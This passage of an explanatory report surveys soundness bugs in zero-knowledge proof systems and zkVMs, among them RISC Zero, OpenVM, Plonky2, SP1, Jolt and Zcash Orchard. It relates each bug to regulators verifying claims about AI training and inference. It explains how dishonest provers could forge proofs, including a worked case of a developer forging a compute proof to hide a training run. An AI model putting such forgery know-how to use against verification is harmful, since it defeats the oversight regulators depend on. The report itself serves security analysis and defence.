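Other teams have made similar mistakes. The zkEVM of the PSE and Scroll projects also lacked a constraint in its remainder circuit, according to Zokyo's *PSE & Scroll zkEVM*. Zellic's *Unconstrained arithmetic operations*, an audit finding rated critical, reports that the Brevis toolkit left division under-constrained for four number types and square roots for three. GitLab's *RISC Zero Underconstrained Vulnerability* records that the signed division circuit in RISC Zero's zkVM allowed two outputs for some inputs, and that the result of dividing by zero was also under-constrained. Integer division is much harder to constrain properly than addition or multiplication, according to RareSkills' tutorial *32-Bit Emulation in ZK*.

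Neural-network circuits divide constantly because they have to rescale numbers. In the earlier example, the circuit divides 4,440 by 100. If it did not limit the remainder, the prover could replace the quotient of 44 with 1,000 and enter a remainder of −95,560, since 100 × 1,000 − 95,560 is still 4,440. An activation of 0.44 would become 10. Multiplying the 2,048 × 4,096 matrix of activations by its weights produces about 8.4 million numbers to rescale, and the prover could alter any of them this way.

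### RISC Zero's missing register check

Developers who write programs for a zkVM don't write constraints, so their programs avoid the largest source of circuit bugs. But the zkVM's makers can still make the same mistakes in its circuits. zkSecurity's *zkVM Security* explains that one missing constraint in one instruction is enough to let a false run pass verification. This exposes every program that uses the instruction.

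RISC Zero had such a flaw in 2025. A processor keeps the numbers it is working on in small storage slots called registers, and many instructions read two registers and write the result to a third. In versions 2.0.0 to 2.0.2 of RISC Zero's zkVM, a missing constraint let a dishonest prover make the machine treat the two input registers as if they held the same value. This affected every instruction with three registers, including division. *Arguzz* (Hochrainer, Wüstholz and Christakis, 2025) found the flaw by running the zkVM with deliberate faults that imitate a dishonest prover. In the test, the machine divided 7 by 7 instead of 7 by 5, and the unmodified verifier accepted a proof that the remainder was 0 instead of 2.

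RISC Zero paid a $50,000 bounty. The fix, included in version 2.1.0, changed 11 files in the software that defines the constraints and 32 in the zkVM. Hochrainer and colleagues report that all clients moved to the new release. Verifiers also need replacing, because old ones still accept proofs made with the faulty circuit. RISC Zero disabled version 2.0 on the official routers that direct blockchain applications to the right verifier, but applications that did not use a router had to change their own code.

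A regulator would be in the same position as those applications, and would also have to decide what to do with the proofs it had already accepted. A valid proof from version 2.0.1 shows that the prover satisfied the faulty circuit, which a dishonest prover could also have done. The developer would therefore have to prove its past claims again with the repaired version, which is possible only if it has kept the weights and inputs.

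The regulator could not have learned from public severity scores how serious the flaw was. RISC Zero rated it "Critical", according to GitLab's public advisory *CVE-2025-52484* (2025), which reproduces the company's account. GitLab scored it 5.3 out of 10, or medium. *CVE-2025-52484 Detail*, the entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, shows a score of 2.7, supplied by GitHub, with the damage to the system's integrity marked as low. That integrity rating is hard to defend for a system whose only purpose is to reject false claims.

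Researchers keep finding flaws of this sort. Hochrainer and colleagues tested six zkVMs and found 11 bugs in three of them. Three of the bugs broke soundness. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing*, a paper from November 2026, reports 14 previously unknown soundness bugs in zkVMs already in production. The makers confirmed and patched all 14.

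In the zkVM that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose for auditing training runs, one use of each of the eight special circuits comes to only about 10,000 constraints, few enough for experts to review closely. But a missing check in the multiplication circuit would affect nearly all the work the auditor verifies. More random samples would not help, because the faulty circuit would accept the wrong numbers in every sample.

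### OpenVM's pairing library

A program can also lack a check even if the zkVM running it is sound. OpenVM, another zkVM, includes a library for *pairings*, an operation on points of elliptic curves. Many SNARK verifiers multiply several pairings and accept a proof if the product is 1.

Calculating a pairing takes two stages, and the library used a shortcut for the second, in which the prover supplied some extra numbers and the program checked a shorter equation. According to the theorem behind the shortcut, this equation is a valid test only if one of the numbers, a scaling factor, belongs to a certain smaller set of numbers (a proper subfield). The library did not check this (NVD, *CVE-2026-46669 Detail*). A dishonest prover could therefore pass off any false pairing equation as true, according to *AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026). Chaliasos and Pham's firm found the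 flaw with its AI auditing system. OpenVM rated it critical and fixed it in version 1.6.0, and OSV's *CVE-2026-46669* (2026) gives it a score of 8.7 out of 10.

Chaliasos and Pham note that OpenVM's proving system worked correctly. It proved that the zkVM had run the program, but the program had accepted a false equation. The bug affected only code that used the library, and as far as they know, everyone building on OpenVM has since upgraded.

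This problem could affect proofs about large AI models when a developer combines them. To merge separate proofs of a model's layers or training steps into one short proof, a developer can run the verifier inside a zkVM and prove that it accepted them all. If that verifier relied on a library like OpenVM's old one, the final proof could be valid even if one of the pieces was forged.

Ordinary software libraries pose a milder version of the same risk. Veridise has found in several reviews that developers import general-purpose libraries into zkVM programs and expect stricter checks than the libraries make. A normal library often leaves validation to the program that calls it, but in a zkVM a dishonest prover may control every private input. In the design of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the model's architecture would be a private input, so the program would have to check that every part of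 the architecture file makes sense and could not assume that a standard file-reading library does so.

### Plonky2's lookup tables

Proofs of inference use lookup tables for activation functions, and these tables are safe only if every input-output pair in them is correct. Plonky2, a proof system that several blockchain projects have used, accidentally added a wrong pair.

The software stored tables in blocks of 26 rows and filled any empty rows in the last block with zeros. Each of these padding rows counted as a valid entry mapping 0 to 0, so a dishonest prover could use one to convince the verifier that f(0) = 0, whatever the function was. GitLab's *CVE-2025-24802* (2025) gives the example of a table for f(x) = 100 − x, with inputs from 0 to 63. It needs three blocks, so 14 rows are padding. The sum x + f(x) should always be 100, but a dishonest prover could make the verifier accept a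 sum of 0.

Version 1.0.1 fills the empty rows with a copy of a pair already in the table. Users of the older version could protect themselves by repeating entries until the table's length was a multiple of 26. Hash functions, the main use of such tables, were safe. Some of their tables already map 0 to 0, and in general a prover could not force enough zero pairs into a hash calculation to make the rest of the calculation work.

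The effect on an AI model would have depended on the activation function. The most common one maps 0 to 0, so the extra row would have been harmless. But the row would have been wrong for the exponential function, which should map 0 to 1 and which language models use to compute the attention weights between tokens. A table of all 65,536 possible 16-bit inputs would have been vulnerable, because 65,536 is not a multiple of 26.

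### Removing checks from AI circuits

The circuits for AI models contain many checks, and developers have a strong reason to remove some of them. In *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits*, Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied circuits from ezkl and zkml, two frameworks that automatically convert a trained model into a circuit. The largest had 25.3 million constraints. The frameworks build each operation from a template that includes every check the operation would need on its own. Some checks keep numbers within the range where circuit arithmetic agrees with ordinary arithmetic. Others limit the remainders from rescaling or look up activations in a table.

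When the templates are joined, many checks become redundant. For example, if one layer checks that a value lies between 0 and 1,000 and the next checks that the same value lies between 0 and 500, the first check is unnecessary. Such checks made up as much as 48.7% of the constraints in a circuit. Removing them saves money because proving time grows with the number of constraints.

Removing them by hand is risky. Chaliasos and colleagues found that some of the real flaws in their survey began with developers who left out constraints to make a circuit cheaper. Xue and colleagues show with a very small circuit how two harmless removals can add up to a soundness bug. The circuit has three constraints:

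- x + y = 10
- x lies between 0 and 10
- y lies between 0 and 10

A developer can safely drop the second constraint, because if y lies between 0 and 10, then x = 10 − y must as well. By the same argument, the developer could instead drop the third. But if both are gone, x = −5 and y = 15 satisfy the circuit, because each removal is safe only if the other constraint stays. The same pattern occurs in real AI circuits, for instance in the paired limits on quotients and remainders.

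Their tool avoids this by first working out what the constraints imply about each variable, such as its smallest and largest possible values, and recording which constraints led to each conclusion. It then considers one check at a time and deletes it only if everything the check guaranteed still follows from the remaining constraints. It rejects circular arguments in which two facts support only each other. In the example, it would delete one of the two range checks and keep the other. If a calculation might wrap round at the prime, the tool draws no conclusion from it and keeps any check whose deletion would have depended on that conclusion.

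This method will miss some redundant checks, because finding all of them is computationally intractable for large circuits. But on average the tool removed 25.5% of the constraints and cut proving time by 33.4%, with a best case of 72.8%. Existing optimisers, which analyse only the form of the equations, removed at most 0.4% of the constraints.

The guarantee is that the smaller circuit accepts nothing that the original would have rejected. If the original lacked a check, the smaller one lacks it too, so a regulator would still need someone to audit the original. The guarantee depends on the tool's rules for reasoning about each type of constraint being correct. Xue and colleagues verified these rules one type at a time, but a mistake in a rule or in its code could make the tool delete a necessary check. An auditor could reduce this risk by comparing the two circuits and reviewing the tool's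 recorded reason for each deletion.

Published soundness bugs in zkML circuits are hard to find. The flaws in Polygon, RISC Zero, Plonky2 and OpenVM were all in general-purpose software or blockchain systems, and the attacks that Xue and colleagues cite as a warning, such as forged transactions, also involved other kinds of circuit. Of the roughly 60 audits that zkSecurity published between July 2023 and June 2026, none is labelled as an audit of a machine-learning circuit. Neither source is a complete record, so a zkML flaw may well have appeared elsewhere. Most of the flaws in the 2024 survey were found in paid audits, and until recently few people had money at stake in a proof about a neural network, so the small number of known cases is weak evidence that the circuits are sound.

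## Verifiers that accept forged proofs

A flawed verifier can accept forged proofs even when the circuit contains every necessary check. Auditors have found such flaws in several zkVMs and other proof systems, and many of them come from the same mistake in applying the Fiat-Shamir transform.

### What has to go into the hash

With the Fiat-Shamir transform, the prover's software gets each random number (a *challenge*) by hashing the messages so far (the *transcript*). The verifier later recomputes the hash. A prover who wants a different challenge must change an earlier message, and the new challenge is just as unpredictable. The prover can keep trying, so designers make the odds of success on each attempt extremely low. In a system with 128 bits of security, cheating should take about 2^128 attempts.

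This works only if every value that affects a check goes into the hash before the software draws the challenge for that check. For the neuron with secret weights, these values include the commitment c, the inputs 4 and 5, and the claimed output 2. If the software left out the output, the challenge would be the same whether the company claimed 2 or 100, so the company could learn the challenge before deciding what to claim. It would then need a false claim that passes at just that one point, which is often easy to find. The 2^−108 chance of cheating calculated earlier would no longer apply.

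Cryptographers call this the weak form of the transform, and they call attacks on it Frozen Heart attacks. Chaliasos and colleagues warn that a dishonest prover may be able to turn a valid proof for one public input into a false proof for another.

*VRMaaS* (2026) describes a prototype that avoids the mistake. The prototype proves the output of a reward model, which scores a language model's answers during training. Before each challenge, it hashes the commitments to the weights and intermediate results, a description of every operation in order, and the prover's messages. It also hashes identifiers for the request, the verifier and the configuration. A provider therefore cannot reuse a challenge for a different request or with a different version of a lookup table.

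### The same mistake in six systems

The auditing firm OtterSec found values missing from the hash in six independent systems (*Unfaithful Claims*, 2026). Its researchers used these gaps to prove impossible statements, such as that Fermat's Last Theorem has a counterexample.

| System | Values missing from the hash | Reported | Fixed | Time to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jolt (a16z) | the totals that the sumchecks have to prove | September 2025 | 3 October 2025 | under 1 week |
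| Nexus | each component's contribution to the lookup totals | October 2025 | 24 October 2025 | under 1 week |
| Cairo-M (Kakarot Labs) | the program's public inputs and outputs, and the machine's final state | October 2025 | 31 October 2025 | under 1 week |
| Binius64 | public inputs and outputs | December 2025 | 29 December 2025 | under 1 week |
| Expander (Polyhedra) | public inputs | November 2025 | 21 January 2026 | under 3 months |
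| Ceno (Scroll) | combined values for memory reads, memory writes and lookups | November 2025 | 5 March 2026 | about 4 months |

Each repair took one or two lines of code, so the slow fixes had little to do with technical difficulty. If a regulator's verifier had contained Ceno's flaw, then for four months a few outsiders would have known how to fool it.

One reason the mistake keeps happening, according to OtterSec, is that academic papers usually describe the interactive protocol and leave programmers to work out what the hash must cover. In the interactive protocol, the exchange itself fixes the order of the messages. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026), for example, includes a computer-checked proof of a protocol's soundness but excludes the Fiat-Shamir version that the software runs.

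Proof systems also have many modules, and the programmers of each one may assume that another module does the hashing. Hashing takes time, which tempts developers to skip values when doing so seems harmless. Tests with an honest prover never reveal the omission, and tests with randomly altered proofs rarely do, because such proofs have almost no chance of fooling the verifier.

One safeguard is to combine the proof and the transcript, so that the software automatically hashes every value the prover sends. Binius64 was designed this way, but its developers still failed to hash the public inputs, because these reached the verifier separately from the proof.

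Hashing every value does not always prevent forged proofs. The developer blog this-vishalsingh describes a proof system that padded its public inputs with zeros before hashing them, so the lists (5) and (5, 0) could give the same hash. The repaired code hashes the list's length before its contents.

Shared libraries can spread the problem. Least Authority's *Polygon Plonky3 Final Audit Report* lists two places where Plonky3, a library for building proof systems, hashed too little data.

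### Solana's confidential transfers

The Solana blockchain had two flaws of this kind within two months. Its confidential transfers hide payment amounts, and a program on the blockchain checks zero-knowledge proofs that the hidden numbers add up.

On 16 April 2025 a researcher reported that the program left some values out of the hash. According to the Solana Foundation's *Post Mortem*, a skilled attacker could have created unlimited tokens or withdrawn tokens from any account that used the feature. Auditors had reviewed the program before its release. While distributing the patch, engineers found a similar problem elsewhere in the code and wrote a second patch. By 18 April, operators holding more than the required supermajority of the network's stake had installed both.

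On 10 June a researcher from zkSecurity reported another omission, in the proof that a hidden fee is correct. The fee must equal either a set percentage of the payment or a fixed maximum. The proof must not reveal which, so the prover chooses part of the challenge itself. zkSecurity's *Uncovering the Phantom Challenge Soundness Bug in Solana's ZK ElGamal Proof Program* explains that programmers can easily forget to hash this part, because challenges normally come from the verifier and do not need hashing. Before a one-line fix, a dishonest prover could have set any fee and used a false one to create or destroy tokens.

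This time the engineers also turned the feature off, disabling confidential transfers on 11 June and the whole proof program on 19 June. The Solana Foundation's *Post Mortem* (2025) on this second flaw reports no known exploit and very little use of the feature. The program came back more than a year later, according to Solana Compass' *Solana Activates BN254, BLS12-381 and ZK ElGamal*.

The auditing firm Cantina concludes that anyone who relies on proofs needs a way to switch verification off, because an attack may leave no visible trace. Solana could do this with little disruption because hardly anyone used the feature. An AI regulator that switched off its verifier for a year would have to suspend its licensing decisions or check developers' claims in some other way.

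### Missing comparisons in Jolt and SP1

A verifier that hashes everything correctly can still skip a comparison. In May 2026, seven months after Jolt's makers fixed the hashing flaw, a zkSecurity researcher disclosed another flaw in the same verifier.

It concerned sumcheck, in which each round ends with a new total for the next round to prove, such as the 25 in the earlier example. The verifier has to calculate this total itself or compare the prover's figure with its own. Jolt used a shortcut that combined several early rounds into one, and the prover supplied the new total. The verifier checked the early and later rounds but did not check that the total linking them was correct. A dishonest prover could therefore join two parts of a proof that were each consistent but described different computations.

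zkSecurity's *Breaking Jolt’s Verifier with an Unbound Uni-Skip Claim* demonstrates the effect with a program that returns its input unchanged. Given 1333337, the program should have returned 1333337, but the verifier accepted a proof that it had returned 1333338. The flaw affected the version of Jolt that does not hide the prover's data. The repaired verifier evaluates the prover's polynomial at the challenge and rejects the proof if the result differs from the stated total. The auditing firm QED has described yet another Jolt flaw, which involved a skipped stage in a chain of checks.

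SP1, a zkVM made by Succinct, has had even more of these flaws. Before version 3.0.0, it left a value out of the Fiat-Shamir hash, according to GitLab Advisory Database's *sp1 has insufficient observation of cumulative sum* (2024). Before version 4.0.0, a circuit that checks other proofs did not constrain a marker showing that a proof covered the complete run. This code had been included in an audit, according to GitLab Advisory Database. Succinct retired all earlier versions and froze their verifiers.

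SP1 version 6 introduced two more soundness bugs. SP1 splits a long run into shards, proves each one, and uses a circuit to check and merge the proofs. OSV's *SP1 V6 Recursion Circuit Row-Count Binding Gap* (2026) describes a flaw that could let this circuit accept a shard proof that the ordinary verifier would reject. OSV rates its severity 8.9 out of 10.

In October 2026 Succinct disclosed a flaw in the ordinary verifier in SP1 versions 6.0.0 to 6.8.0. Proofs contain tables of numbers and each table's declared dimensions, but the verifier did not check that the two matched. For example, a table declared as 3 rows by 4 columns could contain only 10 numbers. Different stages of the verifier could then work from inconsistent data and approve an invalid computation. EconoTimes' *SP1 6.8.1 Closes a Rust Verifier Flaw That Could Pass Invalid Proofs* (2026), which summarises Succinct's advisory,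 reports that version 6.8.1 compares the number of stored values with the declared dimensions.

Succinct rated the flaw high-severity and found one affected deployment, its own network of outside provers, which it updated. The flaw did not affect proofs that SP1 had converted into Groth16 or Plonk, two older and more compact formats. But those proofs first pass through the merging circuit, which had the earlier flaw in versions 6.0.0 to 6.0.2, so both ways of checking an SP1 proof were unsound in those releases. A regulator would need to know which version a developer used and which of that version's verifiers had approved the proof.

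### AI proof systems built on Expander and Jolt

At least two of OtterSec's six systems, Expander and Jolt, have close ties to zkML software. Polyhedra makes both Expander and zkPyTorch, a compiler that turns AI models written in the PyTorch framework into circuits. Polyhedra's *New Compiler, zkPyTorch, Accelerates Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Machine Learning* names Expander as a prover for these circuits. Benno and colleagues built Jolt Atlas as an extension of Jolt.

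The link to Expander is more worrying because the flawed verifier did not hash the public inputs, which for a model would normally include the user's question and often the model's answer. If someone had checked a zkPyTorch proof with that verifier before 21 January 2026, and no other code had hashed the inputs, a dishonest provider could have changed the question or answer.

Jolt Atlas is harder to judge because it replaces parts of Jolt. Its circuits describe operations on whole tables of numbers instead of imitating a processor. The second Jolt flaw was most useful to an attacker in the part that checks processor instructions, so it may not affect Jolt Atlas. The hashing flaw was in how Jolt combines sumchecks, and Jolt Atlas also uses sumchecks heavily. Benno and colleagues published the Jolt Atlas paper four months after Jolt's fix, but a project that copies another's code does not automatically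 receive later fixes.

OtterSec mentions neither zkPyTorch nor Jolt Atlas, and neither product's makers appear to have said publicly whether the flaws affected it. The connection is enough reason for a regulator to ask the makers, but no published evidence shows that either product accepted false proofs about an AI model.

### Trusted setups

Even a verifier without bugs depends on mathematical and practical assumptions. Groth16 proofs, for example, are very short, but they are secure only if the participants destroy the secret random value from the setup.

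The usual protection is a ceremony in which many participants each add a random number. The secret stays safe if at least one of them destroys their number. This could suit a treaty, because rival governments could each contribute a number, and each would need to trust only itself.

Groth16 requires a new ceremony for every circuit. Changing a model's architecture changes its circuit, so the developer would need a new ceremony. A zkVM could use one ceremony for many models because its circuit stays the same, but fixing a soundness bug in that circuit would require another.

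### Circuits that defeat the transform

In 2025 Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov found a weakness in the Fiat-Shamir transform that affects verifiers even when they hash everything correctly. It applies to proofs based on GKR, a protocol that works backwards through a circuit and uses sumcheck on each layer. Expander and Ceno both use GKR.

Cryptography Engineering's *How to prove false statements part 2* (2025) argues that the usual assumption that a hash function gives perfectly random answers can create confidence in schemes that are insecure in practice. A real hash function is a program, so a circuit can include a copy of it. Three researchers showed how to construct, for any hash function, a circuit tailored to it for which the verifier accepts a false claim.

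In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, on his blog Schneier on Security, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier calls the result exciting in theory but does not expect it to lead to practical attacks. The circuits are highly contrived, and extending the method to natural ones would be a very different task. The attack does not show that GKR proofs about ordinary neural networks can be forged, but it does mean that no general theorem can guarantee the security of the Fiat-Shamir transform for every circuit.

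The risk therefore depends largely on who writes the circuit. A bank or regulator that supplies its own circuit faces little risk of one designed to cheat. The risk is greater if a zkVM uses a protocol of this type and lets the developer run any program, because the developer could write a program designed to cheat. A regulator could avoid this by writing the program or having experts review it, and by accepting proofs only for that exact program.

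### Security levels that relied on a conjecture

Many zkVMs, including SP1 and Nexus, use proofs that need no secret setup and rely on hash functions and error-correcting codes. Their designers based some of the security levels on a conjecture, and in November 2025 mathematicians showed that the strongest form of that conjecture was false.

The prover first encodes its data as a longer string, so that changing any part of the data changes a large share of the string. With a rate of 1/2, the string is twice as long as the data. The prover commits to the string, and the verifier opens a few random positions to test whether the string is close to a valid encoding. The number of positions depends on how far a string must be from any valid encoding for the test to reliably reject it.

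Suppose this threshold is 50%. A string that is wrong in half its positions has a 1/2 chance of passing each opening, so 128 openings reduce the chance of missing the problem to 2^−128. But for a rate of 1/2, mathematicians have proved the test secure only for thresholds up to about 29%, or 1 − √(1/2). A string that is wrong in 29% of its positions has about a 0.71 chance of passing each opening, so the verifier needs 256 openings to reach 2^−128. Many projects assumed that thresholds between 29% and 50% were also safe, because this allowed proofs about half as long.

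*On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (Crites and Stewart, 2025) disproved the conjecture that this holds all the way up to the limit (50% in this example). The security levels of several widely used protocols relied on that conjecture. Two other papers from about the same time also found unsafe values in the range, according to zkSecurity's *Proximity Gaps*. Much of the range has been neither proved safe nor shown to be unsafe.

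Fenzi and Sanso (2025) then described attacks on a simplified protocol in *Small-field hash-based SNARGs are less sound than conjectured*. The attacks affect the settings that deployed systems use, especially those that save time by encoding data in a small set of numbers, so some systems have fewer bits of security than their makers claimed. This is a weaker result than a practical forgery, but a regulator could no longer trust an advertised figure of 128 bits if it depended on the conjecture.

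zkSecurity estimates the cost of fixing the problem. Moving to the nearest settings that nobody has disproved makes proofs and checking times up to 2–3% larger. Moving to fully proven settings roughly doubles both but barely changes the time needed to make a proof.

A team at the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, now takes the safer course of aiming for 128 bits of proven security. It has largely given up settings whose security is only conjectured, according to Rosa Del Mar (2026), a site that publishes automated summaries. The foundation has also offered a million-dollar prize for settling the remaining questions. These were still open in July 2026, when *Open Problems in List Decoding and Correlated Agreement* (Arnon, Boneh and Fenzi, 2026) updated its estimates of how well the known attacks work.

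Another option may be to switch to a related family of error-correcting codes, for which *Optimal Proximity Gap for Folded Reed–Solomon Codes via Subspace Designs* (2026) proves a strong version of the property.

The proven settings look practical for AI regulation. Storing and checking each byte of a proof costs money on a blockchain, but a regulator might examine only a few proofs per model. A developer that merges thousands of proofs would need more extra computation, because it has to prove that it ran each of the longer checks. Cantina warns builders of zkML systems against lowering security settings to make their products faster. A regulator could rule this out by setting a minimum number of bits of security and counting only bits that follow from a proven theorem.

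## Whether anyone would notice a forged proof

Fixing a soundness bug does not show whether anyone exploited it first. The Solana Foundation knew of no exploit of its flaws, but a forged proof that the verifier accepts looks much like an honest one. Zcash, a cryptocurrency that hides payments with zero-knowledge proofs, has faced this problem twice.

### The missing check in Orchard

Zcash keeps private coins in pools, each with its own rules and circuit. Anyone who pays from a pool attaches a proof that they own the coins, have not spent them before and are not creating new ones. The network checks the proof without learning the amount or who was involved. Orchard, which became the largest pool, opened in May 2022.

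In April 2026 Shielded Labs, a nonprofit that funds Zcash development, hired the security engineer Taylor Hornby to look for flaws. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May, and Hornby used it to review the Orchard circuit and found a missing constraint the next day. Wilcox, McGee and Hornby (2026) write in *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* that the flaw had escaped years of scrutiny by many of the world's best cryptographers.

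To show that a coin belongs to the payer, the circuit multiplies a point on an elliptic curve by a secret number in many small steps, keeping a copy of the point for each one. The constraints forced these copies to match one another, but not to match the real point. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-54496* (2026), a dishonest prover could therefore get past the check that ties a coin to its owner's keys and to its *nullifier*, a one-time tag that the network records when someone spends the coin so that nobody can spend it again. The entry rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10.

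Without that tie, an attacker could have spent the same money repeatedly. Hornby and the model wrote a working attack and ran it on a private test network, where it created unlimited counterfeit coins.

Published accounts date the fix to 1, 2 or 3 June because it came in two steps. According to *Orchard Vulnerability Successfully Remediated*, a post-mortem on the Zcash community forum, the network began rejecting all Orchard transactions around midnight US Eastern time between 1 and 2 June. At 00:05 on 3 June, an upgrade replaced the faulty circuit and reopened the pool. The developers closed the pool first because the corrected code would have shown anyone who read it where the flaw was.

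### Why the proofs cannot settle the question

The Zcash ledger still contains the proofs from those four years, but nobody can tell from them which payments were honest. Each proof satisfied the circuit used at the time, and a zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing else about the payment. This privacy is meant to protect honest users, but it would also hide a forger.

Rechecking the old proofs with the repaired verifier does not help, because a proof is valid only for the circuit it was made for. Proving an old payment again would require the payer's private values, and the network does not know who the payers were. Wilcox and colleagues conclude that cryptography alone cannot establish whether anyone used the flaw. The cryptographer Schneier (2026) goes further in *Critical Zcash Vulnerability Found and Fixed*, saying there is no way of knowing.

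Wilcox and colleagues still think it unlikely that anyone exploited the flaw earlier. They argue that it was hard to find, and that Hornby, whom they consider one of the most skilled people in the field, was looking for exactly this kind of mistake with the latest AI tools. The developers then closed the pool within days. If Hornby needed the new AI model to find the flaw, an attacker with the same model had only about four days to find and exploit it.

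These are good reasons to believe few people could have found the flaw, but they are not evidence about what happened on the network. Someone who found it in 2023 would have had good reason to keep quiet, so the experts who missed it would not have known. Wilcox and colleagues also had a stake in the answer, since Wilcox co-founded Shielded Labs and Hornby was working for it. They acknowledge the uncertainty and tell users not to rely on their assessment or anyone else's.

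Although nobody had found a counterfeit coin, the doubt drove down the price of Zcash's coin, ZEC, which fell by more than half after the disclosure, according to The Block's *Zcash activates Ironwood upgrade, launching new shielded pool after Orchard vulnerability* (2026).

### Recounting the coins

Zcash does keep a public running balance for each pool, which a forger cannot change. Payments inside a pool are secret, but the amounts that enter and leave it are public. A rule called the *turnstile* rejects any withdrawal that would take the balance below zero.

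Suppose honest users deposit 100 coins in the pool and a forger creates another 30 inside it. The public balance is still 100, but people's wallets hold 130. The turnstile lets out 100 and blocks the rest. Wilcox and colleagues were therefore right that an attacker could have created unlimited counterfeit coins in Orchard, and the Zcash Foundation was also right to say, in The Defiant's *Shielded Labs Proposes New Zcash Upgrade to Prove ZEC Supply*, that the flaw could not have increased the total supply. The loss would fall on whoever was still in the pool when the balance ran out, and a forger could avoid it by leaving early.

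That moment might never have come while Orchard stayed open, because people could keep paying one another inside the pool and new deposits would have topped up the balance. Shielded Labs therefore proposed a new pool and a rule that coins leaving Orchard must pass through the turnstile. The new pool, Ironwood, opened on 28 July 2026, two months after Hornby found the flaw. It uses the repaired circuit, which the developers have formally verified. Orchard now allows only withdrawals.

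On the day of the change, Orchard held about 3.66 million ZEC, worth roughly $1.7 billion, according to Galaxy Research, the research arm of an investment firm. Two days later, about 410,000 ZEC had reached Ironwood. Galaxy Research argues that if Orchard empties without the turnstile blocking anything, that would prove nobody used the flaw.

However, Orchard will never empty, because some owners have lost their keys, as ZODL, the organisation that led the repair, explains in *When will the migration to Ironwood be complete?*. Lost coins would also help hide a forgery. Suppose honest users own 100 coins and have lost 5 of them. If the forger made 4, people will try to withdraw at most 99 coins, and the turnstile will never block anyone. If the forger made 30, people will try to withdraw 125 coins, and the last 25 will be blocked. The recount can therefore reveal counterfeiting only if the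 forger made more coins than honest users have lost, and nobody knows how many they have lost.

Even a large forgery could take years to show up, since many owners are in no hurry to move their coins. In the meantime, the turnstile prevents Orchard from releasing more coins than people put in. In June, the upgrade's stated aim was to prove that Orchard contained no counterfeit coins. By the time it was due to start, according to MetaTrader's *Zcash Founder Says Ironwood Will Verify ZEC Supply On Day One*, Wilcox said its main purpose was to let anyone check the current supply, rather than to find out whether counterfeiting had ever happened.

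### The flaw that Zcash disclosed in 2019

Zcash's earlier flaw was in the mathematics rather than in a circuit. On 1 March 2018 Ariel Gabizon, an engineer at the company behind Zcash, was preparing a conference talk when he noticed a mistake in an academic paper that the system relied on. The trusted setup described in the paper produced extra values that it should not have. With them, a dishonest prover could avoid a consistency check and turn a proof of one statement into a seemingly valid proof of another, according to OSV's *CVE-2019-7167* (2019). An attacker could have used this to create unlimited coins.

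The company kept the flaw secret for eleven months. Four people knew about it at first, and they fixed it by switching to a different proof method in an upgrade already planned for 28 October 2018. Two weeks later they told two other projects that used the same cryptography, and they published the flaw on 5 February 2019. Smaller projects got no warning, and at least one still appeared to be vulnerable on the day of the announcement, according to *Zcash Discloses Vulnerability That Could Have Allowed ‘Infinite Counterfeit’ Cryptocurrency* (Hackett, 2019). A regulator that used the same proof system as many other organisations could also be left vulnerable without warning.

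The company thought that nobody had used the flaw, for much the same reasons that Shielded Labs later gave. Very few people understood the cryptography well enough, and the team had seen no unusually large transfers, but the company admitted that it could not be certain. The affected pool, Sprout, still contains coins years after newer pools replaced it, so that recount is not complete either.

### Veil Cash and FoomCash

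When a forged proof takes money out of a public account, people notice quickly. In February 2026 someone took all 2.9 ETH, worth about $5,000, from a pool at Veil Cash, a small privacy service. A few days later the same method emptied the contracts of FoomCash, an online lottery that ran on two blockchains.

Both services used Groth16 proofs, and their developers had skipped the last step of the trusted setup. Two values in the verifier that should have been random and different were still set to the same default, so anyone could make the verifier accept a withdrawal without having deposited anything. Finishing the setup and installing the resulting verifier fixes the flaw.

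zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected* reports that *white hats*, researchers who use a flaw to get funds to safety before a criminal can, emptied FoomCash's contracts on both blockchains. Early reports had described a theft, and the news page of the exchange MEXC attributed losses of about $427,000 on one of the blockchains to a malicious actor. zkSecurity says the websites that reported an attack were wrong. One of the two white hats was a member of its team, so it is well placed to know what happened but is not a neutral witness. Rekt, which reports on cryptocurrency hacks, also describes both operations as white-hat rescues in *The Unfinished Proof*. Estimates of the total removed range from about $1.4 million (zkSecurity) to $2.26 million (Rekt).

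The Veil Cash exploiter's motives are less clear. Rekt's *Default Settings* reports that this person returned the money later the same day without explanation.

zkSecurity called Veil Cash and FoomCash the first two known exploits of live zero-knowledge circuits. With Aztec Connect, the public record now contains at least three cases, while Chaliasos and colleagues knew of none in 2024.

In all three, money visibly disappeared from an account. This probably reflects how people discover forged proofs and isn't evidence that forgers prefer such targets. Someone who used the Orchard flaw carefully would not appear in the record, so we can infer little about the total number of exploits from the few we know about.

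### What a regulator could recount

A forged proof about AI would leave even fewer traces than a forged payment. If a developer falsely proved that a training run used 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the EU threshold, no money would be missing and no customer would complain. To detect the forgery, a regulator would need a check like the turnstile, based on a quantity it can measure without the proof and compare with what the proof claims.

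*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to detect unauthorised training, including energy monitoring, customs data, data-centre inspections and chip location tracking. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose adding a device that records traffic between servers.

An inventory of a developer's chips gives an upper limit on how much computing it can have done. A company with 1,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, could carry out at most 7.8 × 10^24 operations in 90 days. If it had no access to other chips, it could not have completed a run above the EU threshold in that time, so it could not have used a forged proof to hide one.

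For a larger developer, the limit is too loose to help. With 10,000 of the same chips, a developer has 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. If the chips average half their peak speed, a run of 5 million chip-hours performs 9 × 10^24 operations and one of 9 million performs 1.6 × 10^25. Both fit easily within the total, so the developer could use 9 million, forge a proof for 5 million, and claim the other 4 million went to serving customers.

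With the inventory, the regulator would catch this lie only if it could also check the chips' other uses. The developer would then have to invent 4 million chip-hours of customer traffic that matched its sales and other records. The turnstile is simpler to apply because it requires only one balance for each pool, not a record of what people did with the coins inside.

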